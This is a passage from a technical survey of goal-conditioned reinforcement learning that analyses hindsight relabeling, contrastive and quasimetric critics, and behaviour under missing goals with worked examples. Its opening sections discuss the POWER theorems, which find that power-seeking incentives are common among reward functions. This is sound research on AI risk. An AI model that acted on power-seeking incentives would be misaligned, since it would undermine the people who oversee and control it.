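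D and the pit satisfy this condition. The only future from the pit is to stay there. Swapping the labels of D and the pit turns that future into staying at D, which is one of the futures from D. Suppose the pit has more POWER than D under some prior, and we swap the rewards of D and the pit.

1. An agent at D can now stay there and collect what it would have collected in the pit before the swap. D therefore has at least as much POWER now as the pit had before.
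2. An agent in the pit now collects what it would have collected by staying at D before the swap. The pit therefore has at most as much POWER now as D had before.
3. Putting these together gives

D after ≥ pit before > D before ≥ pit after

The swap turns every prior that favors the pit into one that favors D. It never turns two different priors into the same one, so at least as many priors favor D as favor the pit. Step 2 works because swapping the same pair twice restores the original labels, which is why the theorem requires labels to be swapped in pairs.

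The condition is hard to satisfy. It fails even for C and D, because the direct walk from D to A takes three steps and no direct walk from C takes more than two, so this theorem did not guarantee C's win in the vote above. Irregular randomness in the environment can also prevent an exact copy. And because each theorem compares only two states, the results don't always combine into a ranking. Most priors may favour B over A, and most may favour C over B, but those that favour both may not be a majority.

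### Real goals are not random permutations

The vote gives every permutation the same weight, but people don't choose goals that way. If someone builds an agent to inspect the pit, only the last row of the orbit table matters. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this row applies should give the same chance to D having more POWER than C, although D loses the vote four to one.

Many permutations are also goals that nobody would choose. For example, permuting the rewards of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for clean floors could make it seek a particular arrangement of dirt. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. They add that designers try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem supports this worry by showing that power-seeking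 incentives are common among the permutations, but it does not estimate how often designers would choose one that has them.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the counting argument from optimal policies to any decision-maker whose choice can be redirected by changing a parameter. In one example, the agent chooses A if the parameter is 1 and B if it is any number from 2 to 6. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects the agent from A to B, so most settings lead to B. The argument does not apply to an agent that always chooses A. For a goal-conditioned agent, the parameter could be the goal, but one would still need to know how often each goal occurs.

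### Choosing goals in hindsight

Some goals appear in training more often than others, and these frequencies supply a prior over goals. Much of this prior comes from a technique that *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced to help agents learn when success is rare. After an attempt fails, the agent learns from it again as if it had been aiming for a state it did reach. This is possible because the goal affects the agent's choices but not how the world responds to them.

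In the simplest test, the agent flips one bit at a time to turn one random string into another. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an untrained agent almost never reaches its target. DQN alone solved the task with up to 13 bits, and DQN with hindsight experience replay solved it with up to 50.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways to choose the substitute goals in tasks with a simulated robot arm. Picking states that the agent reached later in the same episode worked best, with four or eight substitutes for each original goal. It was the only method that almost completely solved a task in which the arm slides a puck to a target beyond its reach. Picking states from any point in training worked worst. With four substitutes per original, four fifths of the goals used in training are substitutes, so the goals that train an agent well can be very different from a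 sample that weights all goals equally.

### A different set of goals for every state

*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) writes the distribution of training examples as

ρ(s,a) × p⁺(g | s,a)

Here ρ(s,a) is how often the state and action occur, and p⁺ is the distribution of states the agent reaches afterwards. Since p⁺ depends on s, each state has its own goal prior. In an average over a training batch, different states are therefore scored on different goals.

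Suppose the recordings in the five-state world come from an agent that always moves right, and the substitute goal is the state k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. An agent in the pit stays there. The averages are then as follows, even if every value in the critic is correct.

| State | Every goal equally likely | Later states only | Typical mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.888 | 0.778 | 0.855 |
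| B | 0.942 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| C | 0.960 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| D | 0.942 | 1 | 0.983 |
| Pit | 0.200 | 1 | 0.760 |

When goals are drawn only from later states, the pit gets a perfect score because the agent never has to leave it. The last column uses the proportions in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), where the goal is the current state 20 per cent of the time, a later state 50 per cent and a random state from the data 30 per cent. If the data contain the five states equally often, D ranks first under this mixture, and its lead over the pit shrinks from 0.742 to 0.223.

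Mixtures like this are standard. Park and colleagues draw goals from up to four sources: the current state, nearby later states, later states chosen uniformly, and random states from the data. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) also favours nearer later states. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still trains on a mixture of current, later and random states.

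To compare states fairly, one has to score them all on the same goals, however the critic was trained. Random states from the data can serve as those goals, but their weights still depend on what the recorded agent did. If every recording starts at A, moves right and contains ten states, six of the ten are the pit, well above the 32 per cent at which D overtakes C.

### When hindsight changes the values themselves

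In a deterministic environment, with unlimited data and a large enough network, the critic would learn the correct value for every pair of state and goal, no matter how often each goal appeared. In practice, it learns the common pairs better. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) warns that training on a broad goal distribution can leave the policy suboptimal for particular goals, especially if the data are noisy or the network is small. Its method fine-tunes the agent on relevant data after the agent receives its goal.

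State-goal pairs that never appear are a bigger problem for the goal-agnostic component. A recording that enters the pit never reaches A afterwards, so hindsight goals alone give the critic no direct evidence that A is unreachable from the pit. The critic has to learn this from random goals or generalize from other states.

Chance introduces another error, which *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls hindsight bias. In its example, an agent has to walk around a cliff to reach its goal. When the agent falls, hindsight relabeling replaces the original goal, so the critic learns about that goal only from successful attempts and can underestimate the danger of walking near the edge.

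The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where goal g has a value of 0.9 or to one where it has a value of 0.1. The correct average is 0.5. But the agent reaches g more often from the first state, so hindsight also selects g more often there. If it does so in proportion to the two values, the average over the relabelled examples is

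0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

*GTRL* (2026) corrects for this by weighting each relabelled example by V(s,g)/V(s′,g), where s′ is the state the agent landed in. Lucky landings then count for less and unlucky ones for more, which restores the average to 0.5. The method limits how large or small the weights can be, so the correction may be incomplete. If the agent never reaches g from the second state, hindsight provides no examples that could be given more weight, so they have to come from random goals.

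For the same reason, hindsight bias can affect the state term. A risky state can appear good for many goals at once if the critic learns about each goal mainly from attempts in which the agent survived.

### Goals that spread as the agent learns

Hindsight also changes the goal prior over time, which Andrychowicz and colleagues call an implicit curriculum. An untrained agent reaches only easy states, and harder ones become goals as it improves.

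Other methods choose the goals deliberately. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) explains that uniform sampling wastes effort on goals that are trivial, unreachable or redundant. Some curricula therefore favour goals on which the agent is making progress, while others favour goals at the edge of what it has explored, or rarely visited regions. The paper applies a similar idea to recorded data by learning a distribution of training tasks from the recorded behaviour instead of sampling tasks uniformly.

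In the five-state world, a curriculum that spreads outward from A changes the best state several times. If the goals are A and B, with equal weights, those two states tie for best. Adding C as a goal makes B the best, adding D makes B and C tie, and adding the pit makes C the best. If the curriculum then concentrated on the pit because it was new, D would overtake C. The world stays the same throughout, so a change in a critic's average during training may reflect a change in the goals as well as an improvement in the agent.

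### Training for a stated prior

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, makes the prior an explicit part of the training objective. The agent summarises each reward function r as a short vector z and then follows the policy for that z. Training minimises

loss = −(average over r of the value of policy z(r) under r)

The values are also averages over starting states. If z contains everything about the reward, the lowest possible loss is minus the average optimal value. If z contains nothing about the reward, the agent can do no better than the best policy for the average reward. These two cases correspond to the two averages compared earlier. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a given z is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share that z. The features used to compute z therefore determine which rewards the agent treats as the same.

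Ollivier considers several priors that assume little about future tasks:

- **Dense Gaussian rewards.** Every state has a normally distributed reward. In the white-noise version, rewards in different states are independent, while in a smoother version, successive states tend to have similar rewards.
- **Random goals.** A single state, drawn from the data, has a reward.
- **Scattered rewards.** A few random states have rewards, which can be positive or negative. With more and more of them, suitably scaled, this prior approaches white noise.

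Fitting successor-feature weights to a reward by regression implicitly assumes a white-noise prior over rewards. The paper also shows that VISR, an earlier method that learns distinct skills, comes close to minimising the loss for the same prior, although its designers had a different objective.

The best features depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the agent can move directly to any state and z is a single number. For random goals, any feature that gives each state a different number is enough, because z then identifies the goal. For dense Gaussian rewards, the best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else. The agent compares the rewards in those two states and goes to the one with the higher reward. With five states whose rewards are independent and standard normal, the agent earns 0.56 on average, while an agent that could compare all five would earn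 1.16.

The smoother Gaussian prior only changes which two states the feature compares, favouring states that are far apart. Ollivier shows that the result also holds approximately when the agent can reach every state and stay there, provided γ is close to 1. A feature that compares only two states is useless for a goal in any third state, so he suggests training on a mixture of priors. This is simple because the loss for a mixture is the weighted average of the separate losses. He does not know how well the mixture would prevent such narrow features, and the paper gives algorithms but no experiments.

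### Why the other 2025 paper finds one answer

This appears to contradict the successor-features paper, in which Ollivier found that the same features were best for every kind of task considered. The results differ because that paper assumes that policies stay close to a reference policy. The gain from a small change in policy depends on the squares and products of the rewards, whose averages are the same for random goals and white noise. Scattered rewards add a term that involves only the constant reward, and this term doesn't change the best features.

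A choice between two rooms shows the effect. Under one prior, one room, chosen at random, has a reward of 1.41 (the square root of 2) and the other has none. Under the other prior, the two rewards are independent and standard normal. The average squared difference between the rewards is 2 under both priors, so an agent that picks almost at random, with a slight bias toward the better room in proportion to the difference, gains the same amount on average under each. An agent that always picks the better room gains an average of 0.71 over random choice under the first prior and 0.56 under the second.

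POWER assumes the second kind of agent, so agreement between priors near a reference policy doesn't carry over to POWER. In the successor-features paper, the best shared features also depend on the horizon. In deterministic environments, they are reward patterns that vary slowly across the environment when γ is close to 1 and sharply when γ is close to 0.

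## Contrastive critics and learned travel times, from 2022

Most critics described so far learn from rewards or from the recursion for values. The critic in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead learns only to distinguish goals the agent later reached from goals picked at random. Other researchers train critics to estimate how long it takes to get from one state to another. Both kinds of critic can guide an agent well, but their averages over goals are often only weakly related to POWER, and under one common loss, part of the average is arbitrary.

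### Telling reached goals from random ones

The critic learns from recorded experience in four steps:

1. Pick a state s and the action a that the agent took there.
2. Pick a positive goal, the state that the agent reached k steps later, where k has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹.
3. Pick a negative goal, a later state from some other, randomly chosen point in the recordings.
4. Adjust the critic f(s,a,g) to give the positive goal a high score and the negative goal a low one.

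The loss treats f as the log odds that a goal is positive. With as many positive goals as negative ones, the ideal output is therefore

f(s,a,g) = log [p(g|s,a) / p(g)]

where p(g|s,a) is the frequency of g among the positive goals for s and a, and p(g) is its frequency among the negative goals. Logarithms here are natural. A score of 0 means that taking action a in state s makes g neither more nor less likely than usual.

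The probability p(g|s,a) is also a value, namely the occupancy of g rescaled so that the occupancies of all states add up to 1. The critic's score is log p(g|s,a) − log p(g). Since log p(g) is the same for every action, the actor can learn to choose the action with the highest score for its goal.

Eysenbach and colleagues compute f as a dot product, φ(s,a) · ψ(g). *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) uses the same form for robots whose states and goals are both camera images. In the 2022 tests on recorded data, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross mazes, and the contrastive method beat every other method on five of six tasks. In a nine-room maze, a linear probe predicted the shortest path around the walls better from the contrastive critic's features than from a conventional critic's. So the contrastive critic had learned something about travel times without being trained on them.

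### An average that is always 1

Dividing by p(g) has an odd effect on the average over goals. If the goals come from the same distribution as the negative examples, the average ratio is

sum over g of p(g) × p(g|s,a)/p(g) = sum over g of p(g|s,a) = 1

for every state and action, as long as the negative goals include every state that the agent can reach. This is the equal row total of a single policy's occupancy table, in another form. The ratio therefore has no goal-agnostic component.

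The critic outputs the logarithm of the ratio, though, and the average of that is

sum over g of p(g) log [p(g|s,a)/p(g)] = −KL(p(g) ‖ p(g|s,a))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right is zero if the future after s and a matches the data as a whole, and positive otherwise. The average score is therefore highest where the agent's future is most typical of the data.

An example is an agent that walks at random on a line of three cells, L, M and R. From either end it moves to the middle, and from the middle it moves left or right with equal probability. In the long run, it spends 1/4 of its time in L, 1/2 in M and 1/4 in R, and these fractions are p(g). At γ = 0.5, the ratios are as follows.

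| State and action | Ratio for L | Ratio for M | Ratio for R | Average ratio | Average log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, to the middle | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.059 |
| M, to the left | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.266 |
| M, to the right | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1 | −0.266 |
| R, to the middle | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.059 |

Both actions from the middle state have a lower average score than leaving an end, although the middle is closest to the other states overall and a measure of power would rank it first. A step left from the middle makes R unlikely for a while, so the distribution of states in the near future is lopsided compared with the data.

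The log score penalizes traps. If an action leads into the pit of the five-state world, every other goal has a probability of zero, and the ideal average is minus infinity. A trained network instead gives a large negative number that depends on its training data and how long it was trained. But an action that rules out a single rare goal also gets an ideal average of minus infinity, however many goals remain reachable.

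These results hold because the critic evaluates one policy. An agent may collect data while pursuing many goals, but Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the critic pools all this experience, so it estimates the values of the average behaviour. An earlier method, C-learning, instead estimates the probability that the policy for goal g reaches g. The frequencies p(g) then cancel in the average ratio, leaving the sum of these probabilities over all goals, which can differ between states. Every goal has the same weight in this sum, even if some goals appear far more often in the recordings. With optimal policies in the five-state world at γ = 0.9, the sum would be 4.8 at C and 1 in the pit. These values are five times POWER with equally likely goals.

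### A term that the loss leaves free

The loss described above judges each goal separately. Many researchers prefer InfoNCE, a loss that takes one state and action, puts the positive goal among a batch of random ones, and asks the network to pick it out. The probability that the network assigns to goal g is

exp f(s,a,g) / [sum of exp f(s,a,g′) over the goals g′ in the batch]

Adding the same number to every score in the batch changes nothing, because the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor. As Eysenbach and colleagues show, the ideal critic is therefore only

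f(s,a,g) = log [p(g|s,a) / p(g)] − log c(s,a)

where c(s,a) can be any positive function. The last term doesn't depend on the goal, so it is goal-agnostic in the most literal sense, but it carries no information about the world. A network could have a large shared component of this kind simply because of its random starting weights.

The term can still change what the agent does, because it can differ between actions. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the line and its goal is L. The correct scores are 0.85 for going left and −1.10 for going right. If the network adds 2 to every score for going right, the loss does not change, but the score for going right rises to 0.90, and the agent goes right whether its goal is L or R.

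There are several remedies.

- **Penalise the size of the total.** For each state and action, Eysenbach and colleagues add up exp f over the goals in the batch, take the logarithm and penalise its square. Since the true ratios average 1, the total for B random goals is about B/c(s,a), so the penalty pushes c(s,a) toward the same constant for every action. They describe this constant as 1. Read literally, a sum over B goals gives B, but any constant leaves the choice of action unaffected.
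- **Compare states and actions for a fixed goal.** The network can instead see one goal and pick out the state and action that led to it. The free term then depends only on the goal, so it cancels when the agent compares actions.
- **Use both comparisons.** The free term then has to depend only on the state and action, and also only on the goal. It can therefore only be a constant.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, use both comparisons and keep the penalty. They call the penalty essential, citing the earlier finding that InfoNCE does much worse without it. They compared ten losses on simulated robots, adding the penalty to each. The InfoNCE variants did about equally well, while the original loss, which evaluates each goal separately, was among the least effective. So a loss that leaves a term undetermined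 can still be the better choice when something else determines it.

One can also use the known average to check a trained critic, by averaging exp f over random goals for each state and action. If the result varies a lot across states and actions, the critic contains a c(s,a) term or some other error, and its average score over goals does not reliably measure anything about the environment. In the example above, the check would give 1 for going left and 7.4 for going right.

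Estimation errors can also mislead an agent, even when the loss has no free term. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, trained conventional critics on about two hours of simulated exploration in each of four environments. Under common assumptions, an agent that exactly follows optimal values always reaches its goal, so they attribute their trained actors' failures partly to false peaks, which are states with higher estimated values than all nearby states. Planning several steps ahead with a learned model often helped, since a planner can find better states beyond a small peak. If the same false peak appears for many goals, it also raises the goal-agnostic component.

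### Distances that depend on direction

A critic can also estimate the temporal distance from a state s to a goal g, where a smaller distance means the state is better for reaching the goal. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) defines the simplest version as the smallest number of steps in which the agent has any chance of getting from s to g. If it has no chance, the distance is infinite.

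Unlike distances on a map, temporal distances can depend on direction. In the five-state world, the pit is one step from D, but D is infinitely far from the pit. Mathematicians call such a function a quasimetric if the distance from a state to itself is zero, no distance is negative, and the triangle inequality holds:

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

A route through a waypoint w can't be shorter than the shortest route. This inequality is useful in learning because it limits how long a trip can be even when no single recording covers all of it. If one recording goes from A to C in two steps and another goes from C to the pit in two steps, then A is at most four steps from the pit. Researchers call combining recordings in this way stitching.

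A network can satisfy the inequality by construction. It turns each state into a list of numbers and takes the distance from x to y to be the largest difference xᵢ − yᵢ, or zero if none of the differences is positive. Three numbers per state are enough for the five-state world:

| State | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0 |
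| D | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Pit | 4 | −4 | 100 |

From A to the pit, the differences are −4, 4 and −100, so the distance is 4. From the pit to A, they are 4, −4 and 100, so the distance is 100, which stands in for infinity. The triangle inequality holds because each difference for the whole trip is the sum of the differences for its two legs, so the largest difference for the trip can't exceed the sum of the legs' largest differences. Practical designs vary this idea. Steccanella and colleagues mix the largest positive difference with the average one. The Metric Residual Network, another common design, splits the list into groups and averages the largest positive difference from each.

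### What counts as near when chance is involved

The definitions of temporal distance largely agree when actions have certain outcomes, but they can differ greatly when outcomes are random. Suppose an action takes the agent to its goal at the next step half the time, and otherwise into a trap that it can never leave. The minimum action distance is 1, because the agent can reach the goal in one step, but the expected number of steps is infinite, because half the time the agent never arrives.

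*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a third definition, the successor distance. It is the log of the value of being at the goal minus the log of the value of the current state and action for that goal. If the agent can reach the goal with certainty and stay there, each step to the goal adds log(1/γ), or 0.105 at γ = 0.9. The gamble above has a distance of 0.80, the same as a guaranteed journey of 7.6 steps.

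The minimum action distance has the advantage of depending only on which transitions are possible, so it stays the same if their probabilities change. Steccanella and colleagues can also learn it from sequences of states without knowing the actions. But an agent that relied on it alone would rate a path with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success as highly as a certain path of the same length. A goal-agnostic component built from it would measure what an agent could achieve with perfect luck.

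### From recorded behaviour to shortest routes

The successor distance links the two halves of this section, because a contrastive critic can supply it. Subtracting the score for s and a from the score for being at the goal cancels p(g). The result, however, describes the recorded behaviour, which may wander. Myers and colleagues turn it into an estimate for the best policy in a method called Temporal Metric Distillation, or TMD, which trains one quasimetric network to satisfy three requirements together:

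1. It must do well on the contrastive task in which the network compares states and actions for a fixed goal. The free goal term causes no trouble, because the distance from the goal to itself has to be zero.
2. The distance from a state to any of its own actions must be zero, since choosing an action takes no time. With the triangle inequality, this means that the distance from a state to a goal can't exceed the distance after its best action.
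3. The value after an action must equal γ times the average value of the states that the action can lead to. This averaging keeps the network from counting on luck.

They prove that an idealised version of the method converges to the optimal distances if the recordings cover every state and action. The average of those distances over goals could then measure something like power, although the contrastive scores that the method starts from do not.

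The tests used OGBench, which includes stitching tasks, where the agent has to combine short recordings, and teleport tasks, where some transitions are random. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four methods: TMD; the contrastive method from 2022; QRL, an earlier quasimetric method designed for deterministic environments; and GCIVL, a conventional value learner.

| Task | TMD | Contrastive | QRL | GCIVL |
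|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze, teleport and stitching | 29.3 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Four-legged robot, teleport | 49.6 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, stitching | 37.3 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitching | 23.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

TMD clearly improved on the two methods it combines. But on the first task it scored lower than GCIVL and slightly lower than plain imitation of the recordings, which scored 31.5 per cent. Quasimetric structure therefore helps more reliably with stitching than with randomness.

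Zheng and colleagues tested stitching over longer distances with their multistep version. They built a maze 50 per cent larger than any in the benchmark, which can take 4,000 steps to cross, and trained a four-legged robot on recordings that each covered only four metres. Their method was the only one of the four compared there that ever succeeded. In the giant humanoid maze, success fell by more than half when they replaced the requirement that choosing an action takes no time with any of the alternatives they tried. On a real robot arm, the method could also place up to four objects in sequence, although no recording contained more than one such task.

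### Averaging distances

The average shortest distance from a state to all goals measures how central the state is. In the five-state world with equally likely goals, the average is 2 steps from A, 1.4 from B and D, 1.2 from C, and infinite from the pit. POWER at γ = 0.9 ranks the states in the same order, with shorter average distances corresponding to higher POWER.

The infinity is a serious weakness, however. Suppose the world contains a sealed room that the agent can never enter or leave, and the room is the goal one time in a million. The average distance is then infinite from every state, so C and the pit tie. POWER barely changes, because an unreachable goal adds 0 to the average instead of infinity. One can still rank states by distance by converting each distance d back into a value, such as γᵈ, before averaging.

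The problem doesn't show up in a network because its outputs are finite. With the three-number code above, the average distance from the pit is 80 only because the code uses 100 for infinity. If it used 1,000, the average would be 800. The size of the gap between traps and ordinary states may therefore depend more on the training procedure than on the world.

### When every state is equally far away

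For a single fixed policy, average travel time can be the same from everywhere. The random walk on three cells shows this. Its expected travel times are:

| From | To L | To M | To R | Average, weighted 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Average with shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| M | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

From L, for example, the average is 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 4 = 1.5. An agent that took shortest paths would need only two steps from L to R, and its average would be lowest from the middle.

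The tie occurs in any finite world where a fixed policy eventually visits every state from every other, provided each goal's weight w(g) is the long-run share of time the policy spends at g. The common value is Kemeny's constant. To see why the tie occurs, let K(s) be the weighted average travel time from s.

1. If g is any state other than s, the travel time from s to g is 1 plus the average travel time from the next state.
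2. If g is s itself, the same formula gives the mean time to return to s, which is 1/w(s), although the true travel time is 0.
3. Using the formula for every goal therefore overstates K(s) by w(s) × 1/w(s) = 1. This cancels the 1 for the first step, so K(s) equals the average of K over the possible next states.
4. Take a state where K is highest. Since K there is an average over the next states, it must be just as high in all of them, and in all the states after those. The policy eventually reaches every state, so K is the same everywhere.

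The tie depends on how the goals are weighted. If the three cells are equally likely goals, the average travel time is 1.67 from each end and 2 from the middle, so the ends look better placed. This ranking results from how the walk wanders, and shortest paths give the opposite one. By default, a researcher would probably use the weights that produce the tie, because states sampled at random from one long recording appear in those proportions.

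The successor distance does not vanish in the same way. For a fixed policy and goals drawn from the data, its average is a constant plus KL(p(g) ‖ p(g|s,a)), the divergence found earlier for the contrastive score. This average can rank states, but it ranks them by how typical their futures are.

### What each kind of critic gives when averaged over goals

The table assumes accurate critics and, except where it says otherwise, episodes that never end.

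| Critic | Policy it describes | Average over goals |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of the goal | One policy for all goals | The same everywhere with equal weights; remaining lifetime if episodes can end |
| Discounted value of reaching the goal | The best policy for each goal | POWER, if moves are certain, the agent can stay in any state and one random goal has the only reward |
| Contrastive ratio | One policy for all goals | 1 everywhere, with goals drawn like the negative examples |
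| Contrastive ratio, as in C-learning | A separate policy for each goal | The sum of the probabilities of reaching each goal, which can reflect power |
| Contrastive log score | One policy for all goals | How closely the future resembles the data |
| The same score from InfoNCE without a remedy | One policy for all goals | The same, minus an arbitrary log c(s,a) |
| Shortest travel time | The best policy for each goal | Closeness to the goals, or infinity if any goal is unreachable |
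| Expected travel time | One policy for all goals | Kemeny's constant with long-run weights; otherwise a ranking that depends on the policy |
| Minimum action distance | The luckiest possible route to each goal | Closeness with perfect luck, or infinity if any goal is unreachable |

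## What the agent does when the goal is missing, from 2023

A researcher can average values over many goals even though the agent always knows which goal it has. But in use, an agent may receive a blank instruction or a goal unlike any it has seen. Its behavior then depends mainly on how its designers trained it. One kind of training leads it to central states such as C, while others lead it to search, copy a demonstrator or have no preference.

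### Copying the average demonstrator

An imitator learns to predict which action a demonstrator takes in each state. If it can't see the demonstrator's goal, the best it can do is match how often each action occurs in that state in the recorded demonstrations.

Suppose five demonstrators, one for each goal, start at C in the five-state world, and each recording stops when the demonstrator reaches its goal. The one whose goal is C takes no action. Two of the others go left and two go right, so the imitator leaves C in either direction with equal probability. At D, the only recorded action is the step into the pit, because the demonstrator whose goal was D stopped there. Likewise, the only recorded action at B is the step to A. The imitator therefore enters the pit half the time, although only one of the five demonstrators was going there.

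### Rewards for a goal that stays hidden

An agent that learns from rewards behaves differently. Suppose each of the five states is equally likely to be its goal, and it never finds out which one is. If it receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, the average reward is 0.2 in every state, as before. At γ = 0.9, every policy therefore has an expected discounted return of 2, including one that enters the pit immediately.

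The agent could do better if it noticed its rewards, because it could stop once it found the goal. If it started at C and then checked B, A, D and finally the pit, it would earn 7.66 on average, compared with 8.84 for an agent that knew its goal from the start.

If the reward comes only once, on first arrival, the agent should search even if it doesn't notice the reward. Leaving out C, where it starts, the route through B, A, D and last the pit is worth

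1 + 0.9 + 0.656 + 0.590 = 3.15

before dividing by five, compared with 1.90 for D and then the pit. If C also pays when the agent passes through it, the total for the longer route is 3.88. Going to D first, then back to A and finally to the pit gives slightly more, 3.92. Either way the pit comes last, because the agent can't continue its search from there.

Searching requires memory, since the agent has to go left at B on the way out and right on the way back. A fixed rule that depends only on the current state can't do both. If we leave out C again, an agent following such a rule earns at most 1.90, either by going left to A and stopping or by walking into the pit. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its direction at B and C, and always turns back at A and D, does better, earning 2.17 without ever entering the pit.

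### Acting as if the goal will soon be known

None of these agents has a reason to wait at C. An agent does if it averages the optimal action values over goals and picks the action with the highest average:

choose a to maximise the average over g of Q*(s,a,g)

With the arrival reward, the averages at D are 0.884 for moving to C, 0.868 for staying and 0.2 for entering the pit. The agent therefore moves to C, where staying has the highest average.

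This rule is the QMDP approximation, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995 for partially observable Markov decision processes, where the agent can't see the whole state. Here the hidden part is the goal. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that QMDP assumes all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. Each Q*(s,a,g) assumes that the agent will act optimally for g after its next action, which requires knowing g by then. If the goal is about to be revealed, C is the best place to wait.

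The table compares what different behaviours earn from C, now counting C as a possible goal.

| Behaviour from C | 1 for every step at the goal | 1 on first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at C | 2 | 0.20 |
| D, then the pit | 2 | 0.38 |
| B, A, D, then the pit | 2 | 0.78 |
| QMDP's estimate for staying at C | 8.16 | 0.88 |
| Know the goal from the start | 8.84 | 0.96 |

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* notes that QMDP's estimate is an upper bound on the best achievable value. In the last column, the estimate is 0.88, above the 0.78 that a search can earn. But the QMDP agent stays at C and earns only 0.20 if nobody reveals the goal. The general reason, according to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025), is that QMDP ignores the value of gathering information, so it reduces uncertainty only by accident.

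The assumption is more reasonable when a person will soon make the goal clear. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) studies a robot that helps a person steer it toward a goal it doesn't know. The robot estimates the probability of each goal from the person's inputs, then uses the same approximation to keep the expected remaining cost low. A later version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), points out that some actions, such as moving toward several goals at once, help even when no single goal is likely. In the 2015 user study, people finished faster and with less input than with a standard method that first predicts one goal, but their ratings were mixed because some preferred to keep more control.

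### Two ways to train a critic on a blank goal

Designers can prepare a critic for missing goals by replacing the goal with a blank in some training examples. The result depends on the target they use for the blank.

One option is to train Q(s,a,blank) by regression on the values Q(s,a,g) that the network has learned for known goals. With squared errors, the best fit is the average of those values, weighted by how often each goal appears with that state and action. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes the corresponding formula for state values, which averages the fully informed optimal values using the agent's beliefs as weights. If the known-goal values are optimal and the goals have the same weights everywhere, an actor that maximises Q(s,a,blank) is a QMDP agent. With hindsight goals, the weights differ between states, and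 the ranking can change as it did in the earlier examples.

The other option is to bootstrap from the blank value of the next state, which amounts to assuming that the goal will stay hidden. The target is then the reward plus γ times that blank value. If the agent is rewarded for every step it spends at a random goal, the target is 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2 in every state, so the agent is again indifferent.

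With this critic, a reward for arrival doesn't necessarily make the agent search. If each update draws a new random goal, a step has a 1/5 chance of reaching it and otherwise leaves the agent with the same problem. The value v then satisfies v = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9v, which gives 0.714 everywhere, even in the pit. The critic has no record of which states the agent has already checked, so it counts another step in the pit as a new chance of success.

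The two critics can have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings. Knowing that an agent's training included blank goals is therefore not enough to predict where it will go without a goal.

### Separate values, one policy

Some methods keep a value for each goal but remove the goal from the policy's input. In *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a robot's task has a known list of subgoals. The critic estimates a value for every subgoal, and training adjusts the policy to maximise a weighted sum of these. The default weights leave out the current subgoal and include the later ones, so that the robot doesn't finish one step in a way that makes the next harder.

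Each subgoal's value assumes that the robot will keep following its one goal-blind policy, so the weighted sum differs from QMDP, though the two look similar. If the weights are fixed, the sum is that policy's value for the combined reward, and equal weights on all states would again make that value the same in every state. VADAR's tasks give the policy a direction because the subgoals lead to one final result, and the weights change as the robot completes each subgoal.

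On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, VADAR was the only method tested that learned to load a dishwasher reliably. Saxena and colleagues also tested the critic separately by freezing an imitation policy and using the critic to choose the best of four proposed action sequences. Success rose from 23 to 55 per cent on a tea-arranging task and from 32 to 77 per cent on a tool-hanging task. A critic trained only on the final goal reached 23 and 44 per cent. A version that summed the rewards first and learned a single value failed on the harder RoboCasa365 tasks, although in theory the two approaches are equivalent when the weights are fixed. The separate predictions therefore seem to help the network learn, which is a different benefit from keeping options open.

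### Exploring with the goal masked

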